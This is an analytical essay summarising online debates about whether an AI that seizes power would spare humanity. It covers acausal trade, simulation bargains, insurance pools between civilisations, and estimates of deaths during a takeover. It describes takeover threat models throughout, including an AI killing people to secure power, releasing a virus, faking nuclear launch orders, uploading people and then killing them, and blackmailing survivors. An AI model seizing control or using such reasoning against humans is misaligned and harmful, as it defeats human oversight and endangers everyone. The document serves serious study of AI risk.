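One commenter on Matolcsi's post thinks all these estimates of what the AI would lose by sparing humans are much too low. An AI that can't convert the Earth into an ideal base might lose a substantial part of the future, and in each extra year before it spreads out, someone might build a hostile AI or an asteroid might strike. The commenter accepts that the loss would be small for an AI already guaranteed to win, but thinks much of the loss comes before that point, when living humans could still stop the AI from winning.

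This kind of loss can easily outweigh the others. If leaving humans alive gave a rival AI a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking everything, the AI's expected loss would be the same as from waiting half a million years at Ord's rate. The total loss can stay near a billionth only if the extra risk from living humans is no more than about a billionth.

Christiano thinks a secure AI could keep humans from threatening it. He writes that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. For example, the AI might monitor every large computer on the planet and keep copies of itself elsewhere in the solar system. Asteroids are a smaller worry, because objects as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once in 100 million years, and an AI with factories in space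 could probably deflect one.

The AI also has to stop people from building a rival whether or not it kills them later, and Matolcsi includes this in the behavior he would reward. How much the AI loses by sparing people therefore depends on the risk that remains after it has stopped them. Matolcsi doesn't see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step in a takeover.

The commenter's objection is therefore most convincing for an AI that has just seized power and could still lose it. That AI might kill people as a precaution, and an offer of one part in ten million would be too small to stop it.

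### Whether slight kindness would be enough

Once the AI is secure and sparing humans would take only about a billionth of its resources, it might spare them without getting anything in return. In a discussion under another of Soares's essays, Christiano argues that AIs could easily turn out to be kind enough for this. By "kindness" he means only being willing to use some resources to help whatever weak creatures already exist get what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, and he thinks they would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to this. Soares and Yudkowsky seem to him about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth, and he finds it strange to be so confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than we are.

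As Christiano describes it, Yudkowsky argues that human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track exactly who was related to whom, and used their own feelings to predict what others would do. On this view, nothing in an AI's training repeats that history. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. If many separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds would have had accidents of their own, and their overall kindness should vary less than if it had a single cause. For example, AIs learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and they do better in training if they seem kind themselves.

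He does find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped our instincts while we were fairly stupid, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, so they might train the kindness out of it. He thinks this would happen only if kindness were a significant handicap in training.

Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's preferences in precisely the right way, the humans then alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that the AI would choose the right way. It might grant everyone's wishes, with results that only the most careful people would survive. To give a baby what it wants, the AI would also have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

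He also questions whether humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI that cared slightly about humans might similarly prefer to do something with them other than satisfy their preferences.

Christiano replies that most people trying to help someone will try something else if they find that the person considers the help as bad as murder. An AI could avoid killing everyone by respecting humans' autonomy and paying attention when they object, without a complete theory of what they would want if they were wiser. During the exchange, Soares came to think there was at least a one in 1,000 chance that concern for existing creatures is a common result of the processes that produce minds, though he thought an AI with this concern might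 keep people alive and warp them into something it preferred.

Oliver Habryka, who also took part, expects an AI's idea of kindness to change as the AI thinks about it. The AI might decide that making room for better creatures was kinder than favouring the ones that happened to be alive in 2022. Christiano doesn't believe that humans would abandon 99% of their kindness to existing creatures after long reflection, and he sees no reason to be sure that AIs would.

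A commenter on Redwood Research's notes argues that caring slightly about humans doesn't imply that an AI would spend a small fraction of its resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1% toward apples. An AI that would lose a quarter of a galaxy by waiting a month would weigh keeping people alive against what it could make from that quarter. If its returns are linear, owning billions of other galaxies doesn't affect this choice.

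Greenblatt answers that he means caring that does grow with wealth, so the AI would give up a billionth of its resources, however much that was. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thinks this describes humans well but poorly fits an AI produced by reinforcement learning. Nobody can settle the disagreement without knowing how such an AI's values would form.

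Compensation from other worlds would work with either sort of AI because it would be the same kind of thing the AI loses by sparing humans. An AI that cared slightly about humans could also accept less. If a linear AI valued human survival at a tenth of a galaxy and would lose a quarter of a galaxy by sparing people, the compensation would have to be worth only 0.15 galaxies to it on average.

### People killed during the takeover

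While the AI is still fighting for control, it can lose millions of times more by holding back. Suppose attacking a city would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. If its world is real, an AI that holds back gives up 1% of the universe on average. If it thinks it is equally likely to be in a simulation, it would hold back only if the attack reduced its reward by more than 1% of a universe. Matolcsi would subtract planets from the reward in proportion to how many people the AI had killed, up to a maximum of ten. With 15 billion galaxies at stake, even an extra one-in-a-billion chance of winning is worth 15 galaxies.

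Matolcsi's penalty could still prevent pointless killing. He thinks the AI wouldn't drop a nuclear bomb on Papua New Guinea for no reason, but nothing in his proposal would stop it from bombing the United States if that brought it closer to winning. The bargain would protect whoever is still alive when the AI has won.

People disagree about how many humans would survive a takeover. One commenter on the notes thinks that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have good reason to release an engineered virus once it had enough robots, because people could otherwise fire missiles at it or build a competitor. Another worries that the AI could start a nuclear war by faking launch orders. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

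He also points out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Other commenters object that coup leaders, unlike an AI, need people to rule. He replies that leaders who live off mineral wealth don't need many citizens either, and that mass killing provokes resistance that an AI could avoid by gathering power slowly. An AI may also depend on people at first. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI is short for "transformative AI") argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself as well. People still run the power stations and factories it would need.

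In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die and there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, but they show which deaths a bargain might prevent.

He estimates an 85% or so chance that AIs have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone pays them. He puts the chance that a slight motive fails at roughly 20%, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing each other. That leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. After also allowing for AIs that care much more than slightly and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction. On average, he expects about 30%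 of people to die this way.

The takeover itself kills about another quarter of people on average, assuming industry doesn't wipe everyone out, and has a 5% chance of causing extinction. AIs that want to kill people, or to alter them in ways that amount to killing them, add an 8% chance of mass death and a 4% chance of extinction. On these figures, even if a bargain prevented every death from industry, the takeover would still kill about a quarter of humanity on average.

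In the comments, Greenblatt later became slightly less optimistic. He thought it about 35% likely that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He thought it 75% likely that trade would give them enough reason to do so, provided that they cared about such trades and nobody offered more for something else. If these were independent and the conditions held, at least one of the two motives would be present about 84% of the time, close to his original 85%. But he agrees that the two motives tend to be present or absent together, so the true figure should be lower. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35%.

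Others are much more pessimistic. One commenter on the notes puts the chance that AIs would have even a slight motive to keep us at 10–15% at most, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. Another thinks Greenblatt is wrong to expect outcomes in which billions die and billions live, because people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and the AI would either lose early or exterminate them to end the threat. This commenter expects about 89% of people to die if an AI takes over, and thinks the few who survive might live in something like a zoo.

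## Who would pay for humanity's survival

Greenblatt estimates that an AI that has secured its victory would give up about a billionth of its resources by leaving people free on Earth. Someone with resources of their own would have to compensate the AI for that loss. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares, Greenblatt and Matolcsi argue about who could do so, which might be people almost identical to us in other branches, humans whose history diverged from ours long ago, or other species. The people most like us have the strongest reason to help, but they are also the most likely to have failed in the same way.

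### People in branches that split off recently

A person alive today has counterparts with the same memories and family in a vast number of branches that split off last month or last year. If some of those branches align their AI, the people in them have a nearly selfish reason to pay for their counterparts' survival in the branches that don't.

Soares doubts that the survivors would have enough resources. In his example, 75 even-odds quantum events all had to go the right way after the branches split, so the surviving branches have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight of the doomed ones. One star is about the same fraction of the reachable universe, so survivors who gave away everything they owned could barely secure a single star for humans in the doomed branches, and with any less weight they couldn't secure even that.

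An AI that waits a few months for people's sake loses far more than one star. If the delay loses it a billionth of its universe, the survivors run out of resources to compensate it long before the 75th event.

| Even-odds events that had to go right | Weight of surviving branches | Share of their universe needed to spare Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 millionth |
| 20 | about 1 in 1 million | about 1 thousandth |
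| 30 | about 1 in 1 billion | slightly more than all of it |
| 75 | about 1 in 4 × 10²² | about 40 trillion universes |

Soares's argument therefore needs only about 30 such events to show that our nearest counterparts can't have Earth spared.

Many people would give humanity a much better chance than one in a billion, but on Soares's view this may mostly reflect our ignorance. We can't yet tell whether the facts of computer science allow a civilisation like ours to muddle through to an aligned AI or put the problem far beyond us. Similarly, someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi should give a 50% chance that it is even, but the digit is the same in every branch. If alignment is like this, either nearly all the branches from here succeed or nearly all of them fail. If nearly all fail, the only survivors are people saved by a long run of accidents from a problem they couldn't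 handle.

Our ignorance about how hard alignment is might still matter to some AIs. Greenblatt thinks the trade should work even if there is only one world, provided the AI follows something like updateless decision theory and starts from reasonable probabilities. Such an AI would keep a bargain with humans from possible worlds where alignment was easy, even after learning that it was hard. Soares's distinction matters for an AI that cares only about worlds that exist, because that AI would look at the actual branches.

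### One person's effect on the odds

Soares first spoke of branches that split off at "the last minute", which Matolcsi took to mean the last 60 seconds. Matolcsi agrees that the outcome is fixed by then, but he finds 2⁻⁷⁵ hard to believe over five years, because too many things could happen. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip development, or El Salvador might legalise the genetic enhancement of children and it might work.

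Greenblatt quantifies this using Soares as an example. He guesses that Soares is 35 and that the probability of a takeover would be at least one in ten billion higher if Soares had never been born. If Soares thought he made much less difference than that, he would presumably be doing something else. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have determined whether he or a sibling was conceived, so one event can change the probability by that much. Seventy-five events should be able to change it by at least as much, and one in ten billion is nearly four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵.

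He repeats the calculation for branches that split off only ten years ago. Perhaps ten quantum events could change the weather enough for Soares to avoid an illness and work for one more week. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so the extra week changes the odds by about one in ten trillion. That is still billions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

Matolcsi objects that if no accident of the past few decades could have improved the odds by more than 2⁻⁷⁵, nothing Soares does in his career can either, and he would do more good by buying bednets against malaria. Another commenter replies that people can have reasons to vote even if no single vote decides an election. Soares says that he works for the worlds where the outcome depends on what people do, and that other worlds may be beyond help.

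This answer exposes a gap in Greenblatt's calculation, which he admits is messy. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that our world is finely balanced, and that in such a world Soares's work changes the odds by one in ten thousand. His average effect is then one in ten billion, but he might have no effect in any of the other worlds. The average doesn't show how many branches survive in a world whose chances were poor from the start.

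A weight of one in ten billion is also too small for survivors to make the trade. Even if they gave up their whole universe, they would be offering the AI only a tenth of what it would lose by sparing Earth. Greenblatt concedes that such odds would be "rough from a trade perspective". His figure is a minimum, so the true weight could be much higher, but the calculation doesn't show that it is.

Soares later explains that 2⁻⁷⁵ was the point at which a star becomes too much to trade for, not his estimate of our chances. He thinks 75 events starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough to save a doomed world, because they could change which people were born. Starting from today, his best guess is that it would take more, though he isn't sure. He is confident only that once people can hear the AI's factories coming towards them, almost none of the branches that split off afterwards survive.

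### Humans whose history parted from ours long ago

The further back a branch split off, the more chances its people had to do better than we did. They might have had wiser leaders or different scientists. But they also have less in common with us, and there are many more doomed civilisations as closely related to them as ours is. Soares says that nearly all the civilisations closest to ours are dead, and that distant ones have "rather a lot of fools to pay for".

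People may also have a narrow sense of who counts as themselves. Soares watched a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat, lose, and lament that a different person would get to eat it. If people feel that way about a branch that split off seconds earlier, they may not care much about one that split off in the 1880s.

Matolcsi replies that distant survivors have many civilisations to save, but there are also many survivors, so only the ratio between the two matters. If one in a thousand of the branches that split off at a certain time has succeeded, each survivor has 999 others to pay for, and can have them all spared for about a millionth of what it owns. This works only if each survivor is willing to pay for all of them, rather than keeping its resources for the few it resembles most.

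People alive today may be closer to these survivors than this suggests. Matolcsi supposes that humanity's odds were 2⁻⁷⁵ from today but one in a million from 40 years ago, and asks whether he should then plead with everyone over 40 to promise to pay. Those people exist in both sets of branches, and at one in a million they could get Earth spared by giving up about a thousandth of their universe. Greenblatt similarly suggests that people over 50 might care about other versions of themselves and their children, even after 35 years apart. He guesses that they would care at least a tenth as much as they would about a version that had just split off.

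Soares also considers a much more capable humanity, which he calls dath ilan after an invented world in Yudkowsky's fiction. Suppose humanity is like this in one branch in a billion and survives in nearly all of those branches, while in the rest it is like us and dies out. Each surviving civilisation could toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of the billion lost ones, then spend a millionth of its resources on saving it. By the condition for a trade between worlds, this gives each lost civilisation about a quadrillionth of a universe. That is tens of millions of stars, but only a millionth of what the AI loses by delay, so the survivors would have to spend nearly everything they own to have Earth spared.

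### What the simulators don't know

Soares raised, and later withdrew, a further objection to help from distant relatives. The people of dath ilan can't look up which civilisations actually died. They can only imagine ones that might have, and most of these never existed in any branch with noticeable weight. Soares pictures the real branches as thin curves etched on a disk. It is easy to draw a plausible curve through a random point, but it will almost never be one of the real curves.

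Soares measured the survivors' uncertainty in bits, each of which doubles the number of possibilities. If their best guess leaves 50 bits of uncertainty, they give resources to about 2⁵⁰ imaginary civilisations for every real one. If they also survive in only one branch in a billion, or about 2⁻³⁰, their offer to each real AI is worth about 2⁻⁸⁰ of a universe, less than a star. He thought the uncertainty could easily be 1,000 bits, even for a superintelligence.

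Matolcsi answers that the AI doesn't know which civilisations are real either. He imagines a universe with only two AIs, one in base reality that wants paperclips and one in a simulation that wants corkscrews. Their worlds look different, but neither AI can tell which world is real. God tells them that the simulated AI will receive ten real planets if it gives up one simulated planet, while the real AI will get nothing for giving one up. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet. The simulators would then influence the real AI without knowing what it wants or what its world is like.

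The same reasoning applies to an AI that knows many details of its world. Suppose evolved species align their AI half the time, and each success leads to two simulations of a takeover. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that has just taken over should think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. It knows how strong gravity is on its planet and who ran the company that built it, but it has no idea whether such details are more common in reality or in simulations. Matolcsi therefore thinks they shouldn't change its estimate.

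Matolcsi and Soares couldn't settle this in the comments, so Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. While they were drafting their statements in private, Soares changed his mind. He wrote publicly that his argument about the simulators' uncertainty was "straightforwardly incorrect". He now agreed that if the simulations are convincing and the simulated AIs want the same sorts of things as real ones, AIs as a group end up with more by accepting the offer. Any AI that can't tell which kind it is should therefore accept. He also agreed that simulators could avoid guessing by finding a real species about to launch a misaligned AI and using that as their sample.

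A commenter called dxu still thought Soares was right, and argued from the case of an ideal reasoner that prefers the simplest complete description of what it observes. A description of a world in base reality has to specify a branch and a place within it. A description of a simulated world has to specify a branch containing simulators and then pick out one of the many simulations they might have run. On this argument, the first description is shorter, so the reasoner should usually believe it is in base reality. Matolcsi had answered an earlier version of the argument by saying that it takes no longer to point to a computer on a distant planet than to point to Earth. His physical planets under fake skies would make the two cases even more alike.

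Dxu conceded that it was unclear how his argument applied to a reasoner with limited computing power, which can't tell a very good simulation from a perfect one. Soares agreed that a superintelligence might be hard to fool in practice, and that simulators who couldn't fool it would have far less to bargain with. But Soares thought this no longer mattered much, because aliens could still deal with the AI directly.

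### Help for civilisations with worse odds

Matolcsi's proposals for dealing with low odds of success include simulating societies more disorganised than ours and universes smaller than ours. They amount to asking luckier civilisations to give up resources to save unluckier ones. Suppose societies as badly organised as ours always fail, while well-organised ones are 1% as common and succeed half the time. If the successful ones simulate only societies like themselves, an AI that has beaten a society like ours can tell that its world is real. If they also simulate societies like ours, the survivors backing the offer have about half a percent of the total weight, and they can have everyone spared in exchange for about a five-millionth of what they own.

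Greenblatt thinks this use of simulations matters only to an AI that follows causal decision theory or is otherwise confused about decisions. Matolcsi replies that an AI that trades based on predictions can treat it as a promise between civilisations. Before we know how capable we are, we decide to help civilisations that turn out less capable, and we hope that more capable ones have decided the same. Greenblatt accepts this version.

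He doesn't accept that simulating smaller universes is a way for us to get help. Survivors who simulate a universe a millionth the size of their own can repay its AI with few of their resources, but saving a world with more weight takes more resources, whoever provides them. Matolcsi himself finds the idea confusing. If there is a largest universe, its people will eventually learn that nobody above them is going to help, and from then on they would help others only out of charity.

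Another commenter, gb, proposes that survivors ask their aligned AI how likely they had been to succeed, and run most of the simulations in worlds where they had succeeded by luck. This would make an AI's chance of being in a simulation almost independent of humanity's odds. But an AI with linear returns wouldn't care, because the extra simulations wouldn't increase the total payment it could expect.

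### An insurance pool with other species

Greenblatt extends the promise to other species. In an insurance pool, civilisations that align their AI give up resources to save those that don't, provided the others would have done the same for them. In his example, three inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of an AI takeover, and the inhabitants of each would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. If they insure one another and their fates are independent, each planet's risk of losing its inhabitants falls from one in two to one in eight, because they die only if AIs take over all three planets.

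The pool is worth much less if the planets tend to fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each planet succeeds 90% of the time if it is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. Each planet's overall chance of success is still 50%, but all three now fail about 36% of the time. When alignment is hard, most planets need help and few can provide it.

Soares thinks our position is worse than this, because some members of the pool would find out that they were never in much danger. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat. People might give him money out of kindness, but nobody will pool risks with him. The smoker could say that they would all have wanted insurance before they knew who had a tumour, but the others would answer that they don't smoke.

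Greenblatt responds that everyone would want to join the pool at the age of ten, before anyone had started smoking. He refers to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. An agent that follows updateless decision theory pays even after seeing tails, because this policy earns $4,950 on average. In Greenblatt's version, the outcome depends on the 20th digit of pi instead of a coin, and the agent could look up the digit before answering. A civilisation is in much the same position if it could find out how capable it is but would have joined the pool before doing so.

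Soares is suspicious of any contract that becomes void if a party thinks too hard. In his view, the pool is offering to reward a civilisation for ignoring how capable it is when it decides. The civilisation should accept only if the reward is worth more than it could gain by using that knowledge. Its capability may be harder to ignore than a digit of pi, because it affects all the civilisation's reasoning.

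Soares also expects capable civilisations to find better ways to insure their own people. For example, a civilisation might have a small group of rogues who could have launched an AI too early. It could work out what that AI would want and pay it to save the civilisation's people in branches where the rogues succeeded. He thinks opportunities like this would use up the civilisation's insurance budget before it considered a species it knew nothing about.

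Greenblatt says the pool could consist of all the civilisations that look about as capable as ours, and doesn't need any that are obviously more capable. Even if each had an 85% chance of losing to an AI, he finds it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of them would lose. If one in a thousand survived, each survivor could have the others spared by giving up about a millionth of what it owned. If members were willing to give up a thousandth, as in the example of the three planets, they could save everyone as long as about one in a million survived.

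The answer depends on how strongly these civilisations' failures are correlated. Soares thinks there is a decent chance that the correlation is very strong, because alignment may be a problem that dath ilan could handle but that nobody at our level comes close to solving. A pool of species at our level would then do little better than a pool of human branches. He adds that inhuman members might also save us badly, for example by giving every person freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people wouldn't survive.

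It is also unclear who would make these agreements. JamesFaville points out that people today can't make their decisions depend on what aliens do, and can't rescue anyone. The agreement would instead be between the aligned AIs that successful civilisations build, so humans would join through an AI that might never exist in our world.

Matolcsi thinks that if we decide to pay, this is evidence that others like us will too, so our decision is part of what saves us. Soares answers that a child who sees a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building, and thinks "I would do that too", deserves almost no credit for the rescue. Matolcsi accepts the comparison if our rescuers come from a world like dath ilan, but not if they are genetic copies of people alive today, because the copies' decisions should be fairly strongly correlated with ours.

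By the end of the exchange, Greenblatt agrees that kindness is more likely than insurance to save humanity. He guesses that insurance has about a 35% chance of making a difference if his own view of the risks is right, and 20% if Soares's is.

### Sale to local aliens

Even after his concession, Soares maintained that the simulation scheme amounts to a simpler transaction. Suppose aliens let an AI believe it is alone, and give it two stars if it leaves one to the species that created it. More simply, they could introduce themselves, buy that species from the AI for one star, and give its people another star to live around. Either way, the aliens give up two stars, and the AI and the people each gain one. For this to work, the AI only has to expect such a buyer and preserve something worth selling.

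He calls this a "sale to local aliens", meaning aliens the AI could meet as it expands. The sale doesn't depend on acausal trade or on the AI doubting that it is in base reality. But the AI could make the sale without sparing anyone, by scanning people's brains during the takeover, killing everyone and keeping the data until it met a buyer. This would delay its expansion by no more than the time the scanning took. Greenblatt estimates that running the stored people afterwards would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe.

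Matolcsi also wants humans to run simulations, in case there are no friendly aliens within reach. The AI would eventually notice that there were no such aliens to reward it for sparing humans, but it might still expect a reward from someone outside its world.

Soares thinks a buyer might not have our welfare in mind and might change people into the sort of creatures it preferred. He notes that when people imagine rescuing aliens from a misaligned AI, they want to give the aliens nice things and teach them about friendship, but rarely add that they would rescue only aliens who would have rescued us. He takes this as a sign that such rescues come from the buyer's own values and not from a binding agreement. He accepts that some aliens would act out of obligation, and that his earlier arguments wrongly implied there would be hardly any.

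Greenblatt doubts that aliens who wanted us for strange rituals would outbid those who wished us well. He adds that the AI can copy an uploaded person for almost nothing, so it could sell to both groups. That helps the kind buyers, but it also means that buying people wouldn't be enough to protect them from the other buyers.

Distant members of an insurance pool might also decide not to pay an AI to spare a civilisation, because they could recreate the lost civilisation in a simulation of their own. Soares doubts that identifying the civilisation would be much harder than working out what its AI wanted. He suggests that if such a rescue seems too remote to comfort us, an equally remote payment may not interest the AI. He recommends that people expect "oblivion" after a takeover.

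### Whether the survivors would want to pay

Survivors with enough resources to trade for humanity's survival might not want to make the trade. Even if humans win half the worlds, they would have to give up about 15 galaxies for each Earth spared, and total utilitarians would rather keep the galaxies. Soares suspects that one large universe would be more than twice as enjoyable as two small ones, which would make the trade even worse.

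Habryka isn't sure he would trade for a distant Earth's survival even if he wanted more people to live through this century, because it would be much easier to recreate Earth inside a universe that humans already controlled. TsviBT, another commenter, proposes that aligned AIs simulate many worlds, find people who are about to die and bring them into the simulators' own world. Both ideas produce living people using far fewer resources, but neither stops an AI in base reality from killing the people there.

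Matolcsi's plan doesn't require everyone to agree. He estimates that a year's delay would lose one part in a hundred million of the universe. If the survivors divided the universe equally among everyone now alive, 80 people could make up for that loss by giving up their whole shares. If humans won in only 1% of worlds, it would take the whole shares of about 8,000 people, or a thousandth of the share of each of 8 million. The plan fails only if nobody is willing to give up any of their share or if the rest forbid it. He says a future in which everyone had become a total utilitarian, or dissenters couldn't act on their values, wouldn't sound very glorious to him.

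He is annoyed by people who warn that AI will kill everyone's children and then say they wouldn't spend a hundred-millionth of their resources to save them. He thinks they should admit that they mainly care about humanity's cosmic future and stop talking about the children. But his complaint is about candour, and it doesn't show that survivors would spend resources this way.

### Promises made before the outcome is known

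Matolcsi worries that his future self might not want to hand over planets in exchange for humanity's survival. He now fears that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so a few planets seem very little to give up. A million years after a happy outcome, he and his friends will be safe, and he may decide on careful reflection that he was a total utilitarian after all. He therefore wanted to commit to the exchange in advance.

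Wei Dai doesn't see how anyone today could commit to paying for humanity's survival, since nothing a person does now would bind the people who exist after superintelligence arrives. He compares such a promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi replies that an adult would usually keep a solemn promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. Dai suspects that people today might keep such a promise because they are unsure whether they owe something to their former selves, and that people in the far future won't share this doubt.

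Avturchin suggests that the AI would put the chance of receiving the promised reward at about one half and still find the deal worthwhile. Survivors could make up for that doubt by doubling the reward. But if an AI thought only one in a million survivors would keep the promise, they would have to offer a million times as much, and a trade that once needed few resources would need more than they had.

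Greenblatt thinks binding promises matter only under fairly narrow assumptions, since a good enough predictor can foresee what survivors will do even if they have promised nothing. He later describes a case where promises might help, in which the AI has to make its largest sacrifices during and just after the takeover, before it is very good at predicting distant civilisations. Survivors who know this can tell that their decision to compensate the AI had no influence on how it behaved, so they have no reason to go through with it. A well-specified promise from humanity could solve this problem, but it would help those who lose only if other branches or species made similar promises.

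A binding promise also carries a risk. A commenter called Buck advises Matolcsi to promise only that he will think carefully about the argument once humanity is safe, because acausal trade could be dangerous. If survivors were bound to pay whenever an AI threatened humans, an AI with no other reason to harm people could profit by making the threat. It might also create more humans to threaten. An AI would have much less reason to blackmail survivors who could still refuse, but it would also have less reason to rely on them.

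Matolcsi first tried a compromise, promising to go ahead if the costs and benefits still looked about the same and no serious new drawback had appeared. After the discussion he agreed with Buck that nobody should promise a specific action until people know how to deal with blackmail. If humanity wins and he lives to see it, he intends to remember how frightening the danger was.

### Whether trade should affect what people do now

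Habryka accepts that the trade could work, but he doesn't think it should change anyone's plans. He calls it a "potential multiplier on our success", because humans have planets to offer a misaligned AI only in worlds where they have aligned an AI. Someone who wants more control over the future should therefore work on alignment, and can decide later how much of what they gain to trade. The trade also leaves humans with fewer planets in total, spread over more worlds.

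The objection is right for someone who values the reachable universe in proportion to its size. Suppose humans have a 10% chance of winning, and some piece of work would raise it to 11%. To that person, the work is worth about a hundredth of the reachable universe, whether or not survivors later give away a billionth of it.

This argument is less convincing for someone who mostly wants the people they know to live. If the trade never works, the same piece of work raises those people's chance of survival by one percentage point. If the trade always works and nobody dies in the takeover, the work adds nothing because they survive either way. Greenblatt accepts a weaker version of this conclusion, that these arguments should make people with ordinary moral views worry somewhat less about AI takeover, although he, like Habryka, cares mostly about the long-term future.

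"Multiplier" may also be the wrong word if other species would give up resources to save us. Greenblatt points out that more capable aliens might save some humans even if species like ours always failed at alignment, in which case there would be no success of our own to multiply. Habryka doubts that such aliens would help, but says he hasn't thought about it very hard.

He also warns that this style of argument can be used to prove almost anything. Someone who disliked predictions of a sudden takeover could promise to simulate many Earths on which it happened slowly, then claim that nearly everyone would experience a slow one. Greenblatt replies that such a promise changes only what simulated people see, whereas a successful trade would change what an AI does in base reality and save people there who would otherwise have died.

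Matolcsi agrees with Habryka that working out such trades is probably not a top priority. Besides leaving evidence for an AI to read, he wants people to stop claiming there is more than an 80% chance AI will kill literally everyone, or to explain why his argument is wrong. Greenblatt agrees with him on this, but Habryka thinks "literally everyone you know dies" gives people a more accurate picture than talk of trades across the multiverse.

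## Whether the AI would accept the offer

Even if survivors are able and willing to offer something in exchange for the Earth, the AI must still accept the deal. The commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* who compared the bargain to Alice and Bob dividing a pie also warned that "two can play this game", meaning that an AI that has won can run simulations too.

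### An AI that runs its own simulations

After wiping out humanity, the AI could simulate many societies on the verge of building AI and let the AI in each of them do whatever it wanted. A young AI that had just taken power would have to consider that it might be in one of those simulations, where nobody would reward it for sparing people. These simulations could be short and crude, because they would only need to fool an AI that hadn't yet become much smarter.

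Suppose humans run s simulations in each world they win, and the AI wants its younger self to put only a small probability p′ on being in one of them. If p, the weight of the worlds humans win, is also small, the AI has to run roughly s·p/p′ simulations in each world it wins. For example, if p is 1/100 and humans run 891 simulations, a young AI would be 90% sure that it was in one of them. The AI can reduce that probability to 1% by running about 890 simulations of its own in each world it wins, and it wins 99 worlds for every one that humans win.

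The AI's own simulations shouldn't change what an AI with linear returns does. They reduce its chance of being in a human simulation and its chance of being in base reality by the same factor. If humans offer ten planets for one, a young AI that spares people expects to gain nine planets and lose a tenth of one when only humans run simulations. With the AI's simulations included, it expects to gain a tenth of a planet and lose about a thousandth. The gain is 90 times the loss in both cases.

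The AI could try to change the incentives by rewarding its simulated copies for killing people. Matolcsi points out that offering them more than humanity does would take far more resources than running the simulations. Some humans would give up much more than a planet to save the Earth, which an AI with linear returns wouldn't do. A paperclip maximiser also gains nothing by giving its copies planets from its own universe, because it would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway.

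The commenter who raised the problem doubts that either side would bother with such a contest, because a paperclip maximiser with a good decision theory would consider only the total number of paperclips. Soares agrees and adds that the AI has more control over the number of simulations than humans do.

In his extreme example, humans survive in one branch in a billion and simulate the AI a trillion times there. If the AI counts copies, it should think it is a thousand times more likely to be in a simulation than in base reality. But even if humans gave it everything they owned in that branch, the AI would get only a billionth of a universe on average, however many copies of it they ran.

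Soares first used this example against the whole proposal, which he later realised he had misread. A billionth of a universe is far too little to persuade the AI to give up a universe, but humans were asking for only one planet. At these odds, the most humans could offer would just about match the billionth that Greenblatt thinks an AI would lose by leaving people free on Earth.

Humans could not get the AI to give up control at anything like these odds. With c set to 1 in the condition p·f > (1 − p)·c, an AI with linear returns would agree to a full handover only if p were above one half. Even if p were 60%, humans would have to give the AI more than two thirds of every universe they won.

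For the smaller request, sparing humans, Greenblatt's naive guess is that evolved life ends up controlling about half of all resources. His more cautious estimate is that it controls 1% and spends a millionth of that on saving others from their AIs, or one part in 100 million of all resources. That is ten times what he estimates the AI would lose by agreeing. But Matolcsi allows for a loss of the same size from a year's delay when aliens are also expanding, so on those figures the AI would gain almost nothing.

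### What different kinds of AI respond to

An AI that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't need to suspect that it is in a simulation. It needs to predict that humans who win will reward the AIs that would have spared people, and those humans need to predict which AIs these are. Neither prediction has to be perfect. Suppose, with invented symbols, that humans correctly reward a sparing AI with probability a, and mistakenly reward one that would have killed everyone with probability b. The AI gains by sparing people if

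p·f·(a − b) > (1 − p)·c

If a is 60% and b is 40%, humans must offer five times as much as they would with perfect predictions. They could still offer that much if sparing the Earth takes only a billionth of the AI's universe. But if a and b are equal, no offer is large enough, for the same reason that Soares's human gets nothing for letting out an AI on a guess.

Soares worries that misaligned AIs will want too many different things. One commenter calculates that if it takes 100 bits to describe what an AI wants, there are about 10³⁰ possible AIs, too many to give each ten planets. Matolcsi answers that humans could use a quantum event to choose which AI to reward, so that each kind would get a reward about as often as it took over a world.

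Greenblatt likes the idea of relying on predictions because humans wouldn't need to create AIs that might suffer. Matolcsi isn't sure anyone can predict the choices of such a complex mind without, in effect, running it. He thinks there's about a 50% chance that humans would need some kind of simulation just to learn what misaligned AIs want and which of them spare people.

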